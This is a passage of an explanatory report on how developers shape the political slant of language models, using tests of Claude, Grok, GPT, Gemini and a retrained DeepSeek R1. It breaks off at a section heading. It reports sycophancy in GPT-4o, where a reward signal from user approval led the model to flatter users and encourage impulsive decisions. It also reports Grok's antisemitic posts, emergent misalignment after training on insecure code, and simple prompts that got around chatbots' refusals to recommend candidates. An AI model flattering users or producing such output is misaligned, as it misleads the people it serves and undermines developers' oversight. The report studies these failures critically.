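The test uses the probability that the judge assigns to each option. In this example, they might be 0.25 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.60 for C. The pair counts as even-handed because the probability of C is above 0.5. The model's score is

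even-handedness = pairs with P(C) above 0.5 ÷ all pairs

Claude Sonnet 4.5's 94% therefore means that about 1,269 of the 1,350 pairs passed and 81 failed.

The published percentage does not show which side got the better answer in those 81 pairs, although the judge's choices between A and B do. The model has a small but consistent slant if the left always got the better answer, and no slant if the failures split evenly between the two sides.

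The pair on wages could also pass despite a difference in tone. Both essays might be well argued and cite good studies, but the first might describe "families struggling to pay rent" and the second what "business lobbyists claim". A judge asked which essay is more helpful could reasonably rate them equally.

An imbalance in caveats can go unnoticed in a similar way. Suppose the essay for a higher wage has no caveats and the essay against it ends with a paragraph of objections. Anthropic measures caveats separately, but it averages across the two essays, so the score doesn't show that only one of them had caveats.

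A model can also score well by writing whatever the user asks for. Grok 4 refused almost nothing and scored 96%. This compliance is useful in a writing assistant, but the score is weak evidence about the opinions Grok offers when the user has not taken a side.

### Rewarding consistent treatment

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, set out to measure and correct the differences in tone that such a test can miss. Most of them work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. They asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then Islam. The model listed many harms done by Christianity, but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and criticised particular laws and movements instead.

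Their own test uses 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on the two sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan. The model has to argue both for and against each subject. For the first score, sentiment consistency, a judge model checks the two answers together for 38 techniques of slanted writing, such as selective caveats. The second score, helpfulness consistency, is the average helpfulness of the individual answers.

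Each score penalizes a behavior that the other would reward. A model that hedges every answer treats both sides alike but is unhelpful, while one that always adopts the user's framing is helpful but slanted in whichever direction the user wants.

The team then used both ideas to train a small model, Qwen3-14B. For each training topic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to serve as reference points. Gemini then placed each of Qwen's answers on a scale from 1 (like the left-leaning answer) to 5 (like the right-leaning one), and 3 earned the highest reward. It also rated how helpful the answer was. The reward was

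reward = balance × helpfulness

The reward multiplied a score for balance by a score for helpfulness, so a balanced but useless answer could not get a high reward. With invented numbers, a balanced but evasive answer might get 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, a helpful but one-sided answer 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and an answer that is both balanced and helpful 1 × 1 = 1. On a second set of prompts, the reward depended on helpfulness alone. Qwen wrote several answers to each prompt, and the training made the answers with higher rewards more probable. Each set had only about 500 prompts.

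The table compares Qwen before and after this training with some large commercial models. The last column shows results on Anthropic's mirrored pairs, which the team did not use in training.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Anthropic's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
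| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

GPT-5.5 passed 90% of the mirrored pairs but scored only 38% on tone, which shows how much the pairs can miss. Grok 4.3 did far worse on the pairs than Grok 4 had in Anthropic's test. Grok 4.3 is a newer model and Phan's team used a different judge, so it is unclear whether Grok itself got worse.

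The trained Qwen beat every commercial model in the study on both of the team's measures. That comparison favours Qwen somewhat, because the training judge and the test judge both used the team's list of slanted techniques. The team used GPT-5.5 instead of Gemini to judge the test, which reduces the risk that Qwen had only learned to score well with one judge. The rise from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's pairs is better evidence, because they were worded quite differently from the training prompts.

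Phan and colleagues also tried a correction that required no training, giving Claude models the even-handedness instructions from Anthropic's published system prompt. The instructions made the tone more consistent but reduced helpfulness by about as much, so the combined score hardly changed.

### Side effects of consistency training

The training also affected the model's choices outside essays. Phan's team repeatedly asked the model to choose between outcomes affecting different groups and used its choices to estimate how much it valued their lives. The original Qwen valued the lives of every non-white group well below those of white people, and the training brought all of these values much closer to equality. The values it assigned to people of different religions and political orientations also became more equal. This is a spread in the same sense as in Chen's and Graham's experiments,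 although most people would welcome it here. Qwen's choices between policy proposals also became somewhat more centrist.

The main experiments did not check whether the answers were accurate, which matters because the training rewards similar treatment even when the subjects do not deserve it, as in some mirrored pairs. The experiments also did not look for extreme answers to open questions, which Graham's team had found after training on defensible economics.

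The definition of balance also depends on Gemini's reference answers. If the left-leaning answer on immigration were mild and the right-leaning one harsh, the midpoint would be right of centre, and a model trained towards it would end up leaning right without losing any reward. Phan's team checked for this when it chose Gemini to write the answers, but acknowledges that it has not tried answers written by people.

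### Training on slanted text with honest labels

Developers can rarely find training text without slant, so Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, asked whether a model could learn from slanted text without becoming slanted. They wrote 3,240 pairs of political requests in the style of Anthropic's test and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer them from a strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative or strongly conservative perspective.

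They then fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the first on the requests and answers alone. For the second, they added a label to each request that correctly named the perspective of the answer. For the third, they shuffled those labels among the requests to check whether extra text alone made a difference.

For the test, the researchers used a label that had not appeared in training, "UNBIASED". The idea is that a model trained with correct labels learns that the label controls the slant. Given a new label that means no slant, the model can use what it has already learned about the word to infer what kind of answer fits. A model trained without labels has no such cue, so it learns the slanted style as its normal way of answering.

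The team trained each version five times with different random starting points, then tested the models on Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Even-handed pairs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Trained with random labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |

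Correct labels raised even-handedness by about 15 percentage points over either of the other trained versions. They also made hedging more equal between the two sides. Random labels did not help, so the meaning of the labels must have mattered.

But the original model, given the same instruction to be unbiased, did better than all three. Training on slanted answers without labels lowered its score by 32 points, and the correct labels prevented a little under half of that loss. The method therefore limits the damage from slanted data but has not yet been shown to make an ordinary model more neutral. However, the original model refused more requests, which is a drawback for users.

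Harris and colleagues call the results directional, partly because closely related Claude models wrote the training answers and judged the test. They did not measure whether the training changed the model's answers outside politics. The model could also still give slanted answers, since it followed whichever label it received. Dubiński's team had found a similar hidden effect in GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code. A developer who used labels would have to test the model with the old labels too.

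### Removing state censorship from DeepSeek R1

Political slant can take forms other than left or right. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026 by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that models from five American and Chinese developers were less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression.

In early 2025, Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship. It called the result R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* cites a study in which the original R1 refused 85% of questions on subjects that are politically controversial in China.

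According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text about them in several languages. Perplexity used the classifier to find 40,000 prompts, excluding any that contained personal information. It then fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to these prompts, each with the reasoning written out in R1's usual style. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that finding good answers was one of the hardest parts, and that Perplexity did not disclose where it got them.

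eWeek gives an example involving Taiwan and the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. The original R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 analysed the risks, including possible Chinese retaliation against American companies.

In the description published with *R1 1776*, Perplexity says that people and judge models checked the model's answers to more than 1,000 sensitive questions for evasion, and that its mathematics and reasoning were as good as before. These claims are self-reported too, but in this case outsiders tested what remained of the censorship.

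In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. They used an automated search for topics the model refused to discuss, which can find refusals that a fixed list of questions would miss. They ran the model at full precision and in a compressed form that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. The compressed model refused to discuss ten groups of topics that are sensitive in China, while the full model refused none of them. For example, when asked to explain the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full model described the protests and the compressed one said it could not answer.

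Companies compress models in this way, called quantisation, to make them cheaper to run. Quantisation rounds the weights, which may have undone some of the retraining. For example, if fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.500 to 0.503 but the compressed format can only store steps of 0.01, both values become 0.50 and the change is lost. Rager's team did not test this explanation, but it would account for the return of refusals that Perplexity had removed.

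An engineer at Perplexity confirmed to the researchers that the company had evaluated the full model but was serving customers the compressed one, so the problem reached users. Perplexity fixed it by 8 April 2025.

Language also affected R1 1776's answers. A developer known as xlr8harder gave several models 50 requests critical of the Chinese government, BusinessGhana reports, and R1 1776 refused many of them when he asked in Chinese. He suspected that the retraining had not fully carried over to Chinese, because much of the Chinese text that models learn from is already censored. The result resembles the gap between Polish and Swedish answers on abortion that Walker and Timoneda found in OpenAI's models. The developer tested R1 1776 before Perplexity's fix, so compression may have contributed to the refusals, and he could not check the quality of the Chinese translations, which Claude had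 produced.

Both outside tests measured refusals, and they showed that Perplexity had removed most of the censorship from the full model in English. Neither test assessed whether the model's new answers about China were accurate or fair, or whether 40,000 new answers about censored topics had changed its opinions on other topics. Since Perplexity has not disclosed its sources, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it replaced the Chinese government's slant with an American one.

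## 2025 and 2026: outside tests of whether the slant moved

In September 2025, The New York Times published a test of how far xAI's instructions had shifted Grok's political answers. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and sent them to Grok through the API, which lets programmers use a model without the consumer app. Before the questions, they inserted system prompts that xAI had used at different times, so Grok answered under the May instructions and then the July ones.

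The prompts up to 11 July moved more than half of the answers to the right. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the finding that these shifts were mainly on the government and the economy, while about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, moved to the left. Only a handful of the 41 answers can have stayed where they were. xAI is not known to have wanted more liberal answers on abortion, so the leftward shift looks like an unintended side effect. Telling the model to distrust the media and think independently may make its answers reflect more of what it absorbed in training, which could be fairly liberal on social issues.

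The movement was not steady either. According to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, xAI's first update after Grok's antisemitic posts in July shifted its answers markedly to the left, but the shift disappeared within days. In an example from The Decoder, Grok said on 8 July that there were "potentially infinite" genders, but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

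The prompts also changed factual answers. When asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt because it lacked "neutral statistics". Under the prompt of 6 July, it said the data associated the left with more violent incidents. In June, Grok had cited figures showing the opposite. The new line in the prompt allowed politically incorrect claims only if they were well substantiated, but it apparently reversed the answer without any new evidence.

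Here & Now (2025), an American radio programme, describes how one of Grok's answers changed in response to a complaint. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix this by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his. Both answers are contestable opinions, so the fix replaced one slant with another.

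A replay of this kind changes only the prompt, so if the model consistently answers the same question differently, the prompt must be the cause. The Times therefore provided good evidence that a few lines of text can change many political answers without retraining.

The replay is weaker evidence of what people on X read. If xAI also changed the model's weights between May and July, the replay would miss the effect, because every prompt ran on whatever model the API offered. The survey questions also lacked the threads that the Grok account on X reads when it replies. Reporters could not replay lines that xAI had not published, such as the one about offending politically correct people.

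The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and The Decoder compares them to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that the prompt caused much of the public Grok's slant on these questions.

Other evidence from 2025 is mixed. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. But in November a writer for PJ Media, a conservative website, showed Grok sample ballots and reported the result under the headline *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025). This is one person's anecdote, but it suggests that Grok had not become reliably Republican.

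### Grok 4.20 and one-word answers

xAI released Grok 4.20 in February 2026. The publicity for it used the word "BASED", on the grounds that the model answered contested questions in a single word.

A one-word answer removes hedging but not necessarily slant. A plain "no" is the right answer to whether vaccines cause autism. But if a user asks whether abortion should be legal, either "yes" or "no" takes a side, and a chatbot that used to describe both positions has become more slanted on that question. Blunt answers would be evidence of neutrality only if someone had chosen the questions without knowing the answers and the model was equally blunt when the facts favoured the left, and promotional examples don't meet that standard.

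There is little independent evidence about Grok 4.20. The software company Opper had four models choose between the American parties in its *AI Roundtable Poll*. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the Democrats. Grok 4.20 chose the Republicans and argued that deregulation and free speech would help "truth-seeking", language its developer uses to describe neutrality. The poll was run only once, so it can't establish a pattern.

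### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

The Washington Post tested the next model in the series, Grok 4.3, and five other models in June 2026 (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). It took its questions from an earlier study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, who had written more than two dozen to resemble what people might ask a chatbot. The Post sent the questions through the models' APIs with an instruction to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

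The table combines the percentages in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* with the model versions in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
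| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

GPT-5.5 endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy, single-payer health care and abolishing the electoral college. Its only purely right-leaning answer counted as 3%, so there were probably about 30 questions. Grok's 40% and 33% would then be 12 and 10 answers, a difference too small to conclude that Grok still leaned left overall.

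Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced, but Gemini presented both sides in almost every answer, while Grok took a side in 73% of its answers and divided those fairly evenly between left and right. Claude gave both sides about twice as often as Grok, but its one-sided answers all favored the left, so its answers as a whole were more slanted than Grok's on these questions.

Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles", yet half of the model's answers in the Post's test contained only left-leaning arguments. Gab's correction seems to have changed little, but the Post used its own system prompt. If Gab relies mainly on a system prompt to make Arya conservative, the test may have left out the correction.

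The Decoder noticed that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matches Musk's public views, and inferred that someone had probably intervened on that topic. This is possible, but Grok gave about ten right-leaning answers, and at least one was likely to match an opinion of Musk's even without intervention.

Gemini's score also has a drawback. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour. Many people would call that false balance, although the question is partly about values. The example suggests that Google's correction, whatever it was, did little to separate questions where two sides are worth presenting from those where they are not.

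Google and OpenAI told the Post they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context. The 30-word limit did leave little space for a second argument, but Gemini still included one 93% of the time, so the limit did not force the other models to take a side.

The Post also asked every question five times and used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to sort the answers. The model agreed with the reporter 98% of the time, and the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed roughly stable, so chance is unlikely to explain the results. The reporter's idea of what counts as left-leaning could still have affected the results, particularly since, as The Decoder points out, some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus.

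### How OpenAI's much lower figure can also be right

The Post's 80% doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's 2025 estimate that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. OpenAI's estimate covers answers on every subject, while the Post asked only about contested political issues.

Suppose that one request in 10,000 asks for a short verdict on such an issue, and that ChatGPT gives a one-sided answer to 80% of those requests. The share of all answers that are one-sided in this way is

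0.0001 × 0.80 = 0.00008, or 0.008%

which is below OpenAI's limit. The frequency of one in 10,000 is invented, and political requests are probably more common than that. Most of them are also longer, less contentious or about plain facts, though, so they would produce fewer one-sided answers.

The two tests also count bias differently. OpenAI's grader scores each answer on a scale, so an answer that mentions one side only briefly can get a low but acceptable score. The Post counted an answer as left-leaning if it contained only a left-leaning position, however mildly worded. OpenAI studied its 2025 models in real conversations, while the Post studied GPT-5.5 through the API with a prompt that most users would never write.

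The Post's figure is more useful to someone who wants to know whether ChatGPT will treat a political question fairly, but only if they want a very short answer.

Anthropic's mirrored pairs would not have predicted the Post's result for Claude. Earlier Claude models passed about 95% of the pairs, but Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides in only 57% of its answers in the Post's test. Training a model to help either side when asked evidently doesn't guarantee that it will present both sides when the user hasn't chosen one.

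### Forced to choose a candidate

In October 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models through their APIs whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and state governor. The prompt required one name and added "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes the test, drawing on a report by TechCrunch.

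Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. They recommended the same candidate in fewer than 10% of the races.

These percentages measure how consistently a model picks one party, not how strongly it prefers that party. A model that rated every Democrat 51 out of 100 and every Republican 49 would recommend the Democrat every time. The prompt also says nothing about what the voter wants, so the model has to supply the values itself or refuse. The test is a good way to find out which party a model favors when pressed to choose, but a poor measure of how slanted its ordinary explanations are.

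A district's partisan lean made only a modest difference to which candidate the models chose. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. In these districts, GPT departed from its usual party 15% of the time and Grok 35%, both more often than elsewhere.

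The models also retrieved different sources before choosing. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT searched more often for candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok searched more often for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT sometimes looked up only the Democrat, but Grok was more likely to look up both candidates.

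At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated the test on 30 races with web search switched off.

| Model without search | Democrat | Republican | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3 | 0 | 27 |

Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights" and that Grok's depends on its search terms and sources. The evidence for GPT is strong, because it still chose Democrats without reading anything. The evidence for Grok is less clear, because it declined so often that only three choices remain, and its refusals don't show what it would choose if it had to. Search may have supplied the slant, or just given Grok enough material to act on a slant it already had. Grok also writes its own search terms, so a preference for searching about crime rather than health care could come from its training.

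Hidden instructions are another possibility. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that every API request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens (fragments of text), enough for several hundred words, that the researchers could neither see nor remove. This text might be harmless technical instructions, or it might specify which sources Grok should trust. If xAI was already adding such text in 2025, the version of Grok that The New York Times tested without the usual prompt still had some instructions.

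Still, web search could help explain why Grok's politics look so different from one test to another. Schaul does not mention web search in the Post's test, where Grok's one-sided answers were split almost evenly between left and right. In May 2026, the company Forum AI tested four chatbots and graded their choice of sources. According to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, and those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left. Grok also made a factual error in nearly 52% of its answers about elections, so poor sources may have harmed its accuracy as well as its balance.

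Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* describes an experiment during Japan's February 2026 election, in which left-leaning policy positions led five models to recommend the Japanese Communist Party. The researchers attributed this to the sources the models could access.

However, Grok does not always search for conservative material. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models an open question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days before the midterms. Across more than 15,750 answers from the five models, Grok used The New York Times more than any other news outlet. The difference may lie in the question, because a demand for a recommendation prompts a search for pages that make recommendations, such as partisan voter guides. A developer who checked Grok's sources with open questions could therefore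 miss the ones it uses when a voter asks which candidate to choose.

### What people see in their own accounts

When Convovo asked the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok the same question, both refused to recommend a candidate. OpenAI argued that this mattered more than the API results because most people use the app. Parikh replied that simple prompts got around the refusals and produced largely the same recommendations. Both points can be true, since few voters try to get around a refusal.

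NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows a West Virginia voter who spent hours discussing his ballot with the chatbot. ChatGPT said it should not tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. When he asked about immigration, it described the Republican senator's record in some detail and said the Democratic challenger had published less on the subject. An imbalance like this may be accurate, and it would not show up in a refusal or a forced choice.

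Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy measured such answers in the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes the study, which ran in the last four days before the vote. Participants installed a browser extension that sent questions through their accounts and recorded the answers. Some questions asked directly for advice, such as whom to support in Texas if the cost of living mattered most.

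ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to such questions, or about 0.3%. In Convovo's test, a related model almost always gave one. The comparison isn't exact, because the Princeton questions did not forbid hedging and the app may have used a different model. Still, it shows that forcing a choice through the API reveals little about what the app will openly tell a voter. The app adds OpenAI's instructions and tools, and can use saved information about the user.

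The Princeton team was mainly interested in that memory. The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing has changed. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing which setting had produced it. The effect of memory is then

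effect = average difference (on versus off) − average difference (off versus off)

The team found that two answers typically differed by roughly 0.1 points (0.12 standard deviations) more when one was written with memory on than when both were written with it off. Memory also moved answers towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the sources and tone hardly differed.

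These results are preliminary and the effect is small. The study may also understate personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The study compared two settings of the same chatbot, so it did not test whether ChatGPT's answers leaned left overall, as the Post's test would suggest they did.

But a slant of this kind is particularly hard for developers to detect. If memory moves answers to the left for Democrats and to the right for Republicans, the two shifts largely cancel out in an average over all users. A test through the API has no user history, so it would not produce the shifts at all. OpenAI could make ChatGPT neutral by both measures while it still told Democrats and Republicans slightly more of what they already believed.

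## How much control over a model's values the cases show

A developer can control one aspect of a model's politics without controlling another, so it helps to ask five questions. Can the developer choose which direction the answers move? Can it choose how far they move, so that a correction stops at the intended point? Can it limit the change to certain topics, so that changing the answers about wages doesn't change those about abortion? Does the change persist in later versions, in other languages and in other products? And can the developer foresee the result before the public sees it?

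The table rates the main cases. "Unknown" means the developer has not published enough about its training or aims, or nobody has reported a suitable test.

| Case | Direction | Size | Limits | Persistence | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images, 2024 | Yes | No | No | Unknown | No |
| Grok's prompts, May to July 2025 | Partly | Unknown | No | No | No |
| Grok's training | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
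| Llama 4 | Yes, according to Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude's character training | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Unknown |
| R1 1776 | Yes | Mostly | Unknown | No | No |
| Qwen3-14B, consistency training | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Unknown |
| GPT-4.1, economics answers | Yes | Unknown | No | Unknown | Partly |

Developers did best on direction. No case gets a "yes" for limits. Four failed, and nobody has published a proper check of the other four. Grok's prompts get "unknown" for size because xAI never said how far it wanted the answers to move. Claude gets "partly" for persistence because it did well on mirrored pairs of requests but much less well when The Washington Post asked for very short answers.

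### The argument that developers lack control

The argument against developers having much control over a model's values is that trying to change its politics is likely to produce something they did not want. It rests on three claims: attempts to correct a slant often go too far, as Gemini's images did; training a model on one subject changes its answers on others; and even specialists cannot say in advance what will change, since most of those surveyed failed to predict emergent misalignment.

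Cooper, drawing largely on the AI researcher Andreas Schou, makes the strongest claim about how limited this control is. In their view, pretraining fixes a model's main associations early, and later training only adds gates that block certain answers. They think adjusting every parameter would degrade or break the model. A company could pretrain a new model on conservative writing, excluding Nazi texts, but they think this would be very expensive and the model would be weaker because it would have less text to learn from. Schou says there is "only one LLM", the distribution of natural language, and Cooper expects large models to converge on similar behaviour.

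Others make more modest claims. Graham and colleagues cite Grok's praise of genocidal violence and two non-political failures at OpenAI as signs that control remains fragile. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who said that in 2005 he would have thought it too pessimistic to predict an accidental MechaHitler. Musk himself wrote on 12 July 2025 that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" chatbot and MechaHitler, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. He had spent several hours on the system prompt and blamed "too much garbage" in the foundation model, the model on which Grok runs.

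Cooper and Schou overstate their case. Developers routinely adjust all of a model's parameters during fine-tuning without breaking it. Models trained on similar text can also end up with different politics. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 nearly always recommended opposite parties. Web search may explain much of Grok's choice, but xAI has some control over how Grok searches. The idea of gates has more support, because GPT-4o still had a few harmful answers hidden in it after Dubiński's team retrained it on ordinary conversations.

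The claim about foresight relies heavily on one survey about one surprising result, and researchers have made some progress since. Li and colleagues could tell from the original model which prompts would draw the most harmful answers after bad training. But their main measure compares only prompts, so a training set with the same questions and good answers would give the same distances. A developer can therefore use the measure to predict where harm will appear, but not whether an innocent-looking dataset will cause any.

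The few-shot preview that Graham's team recommends has a similar gap. It worked well on a dataset that trains a model to claim consciousness, where the preview averaged 27.4% and the fine-tuned model 31.5%. But on the insecure-code data, the prompted model did not become broadly harmful. Graham's team counts this as correct behaviour because prompting cannot override safety training, but a developer relying on the preview would have had no warning.

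### The argument that they have it

The opposite argument is that xAI seems to be in control, because it can move Grok's answers where its owner wants them and undo the changes it regrets. Its prompts pushed more than half of the answers to the right, and Grok's answer on the greatest threat to the West changed to low fertility rates after Musk complained (New England Public Media, 2025). When instructions caused a scandal, xAI withdrew them within hours.

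The Decoder takes this view, attributing the slant of the public Grok to "deliberate editorial choices". In Fortune (2025), Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, traced Grok's rightward tilt in early July to the new prompt. The NDTV opinion piece *Elon Musk's chatbot can be non-woke or truthful, not both* rejects xAI's claim that a programming error caused one of Grok's replies and says Grok was "behaving exactly as prompted". After xAI withdrew the line about misinformation in February 2025, Babuschkin said "the system is working as it should", according to Fortune (2025). James Medlock, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the MechaHitler episode an alignment success, "given Elon's posts".

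Grok's shift to the right is evidence of control over the direction of its slant, but the shift was uneven. The New York Times titled its article "How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image", yet the passage FlowingData quotes says the leftward answers exposed the "potential limits" Musk faces. Both descriptions are fair, because Musk could get a particular answer changed quickly, but the prompts did not give Grok a consistent outlook.

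Withdrawing an instruction is also much easier than writing a good one, because a company that has kept the old prompt can restore it without understanding what went wrong. In February, May and July 2025, xAI withdrew instructions only after users had seen the results.

Medlock was probably joking, but his remark raises the problem that nobody can call a result a failure of control without knowing what the developer wanted. xAI disabled Grok's account and apologised for the antisemitic posts, so it presumably did not want them. It gave no similar sign that the answer on fertility was unwanted.

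### Prompts, haste and missing headlines

The most famous failures, Gemini's historical pictures and Grok's antisemitic posts, seem to have come largely from instructions, so they are weak evidence about what careful training could achieve. When Graham's team described a person in the system prompt, such as an economist who emphasises market efficiency, the model's tone changed a lot but its ideology changed less coherently. This fits Roon's complaint that prompting leaves a model full of contradictions.

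Training may be difficult too. Roon also wrote that people had "no idea how hard" it was to make a model even centrist after preference training. Musk's comment also suggests this, though it is hard to square with his company's apology. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown* quotes xAI as saying that the cause of the posts was "independent of the underlying language model", but a day later Musk blamed the foundation model. Both statements could be true if the old instructions caused the posts and the model's training made it hard to write any prompt that produced moderate answers. Still, a few hours of work on a prompt shows little about what is technically possible.

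Haste may explain much of what went wrong. Brin blamed Gemini's errors on inadequate testing, and anonymous sources described an xAI safety team of two or three people. Mowshowitz called Grok's case a "Skill Issue", meaning that a competent developer could have avoided it, and thought xAI should at least have tested its changes first. He did not find this very reassuring, because he thought a lack of skill in such cases usually means the problem will continue.

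The record is also biased towards failure, because few people write about small improvements in a chatbot's fairness. The well-known cases therefore show that serious failures happen, but not how often. But some less dramatic failures go unreported too. Perplexity was already serving a model that refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square when researchers found the problem with an automated search.

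A different objection to the experiments on spread is that they may exaggerate it. Minder and colleagues, whose work Graham's team cites, argue that training on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and the spread did shrink when Graham's team mixed in ordinary data. OpenAI's accounts of two failures in its own large-scale training, neither of them political, help to test this objection.

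### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says its adjustments were meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. Instead, the update made the model more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

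OpenAI trains the model on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the weights it gave these signals, but invented numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on approval, the totals are

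honest = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

flattering = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

With equal weights, the honest answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75. Training would now favour flattery, although nobody at the company had asked for it.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and the users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

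OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, had a review process with several stages, and ran its existing tests. A missing test explains the failure better than haste does, though OpenAI also admits it gave too little weight to its testers' doubts.

### The goblins

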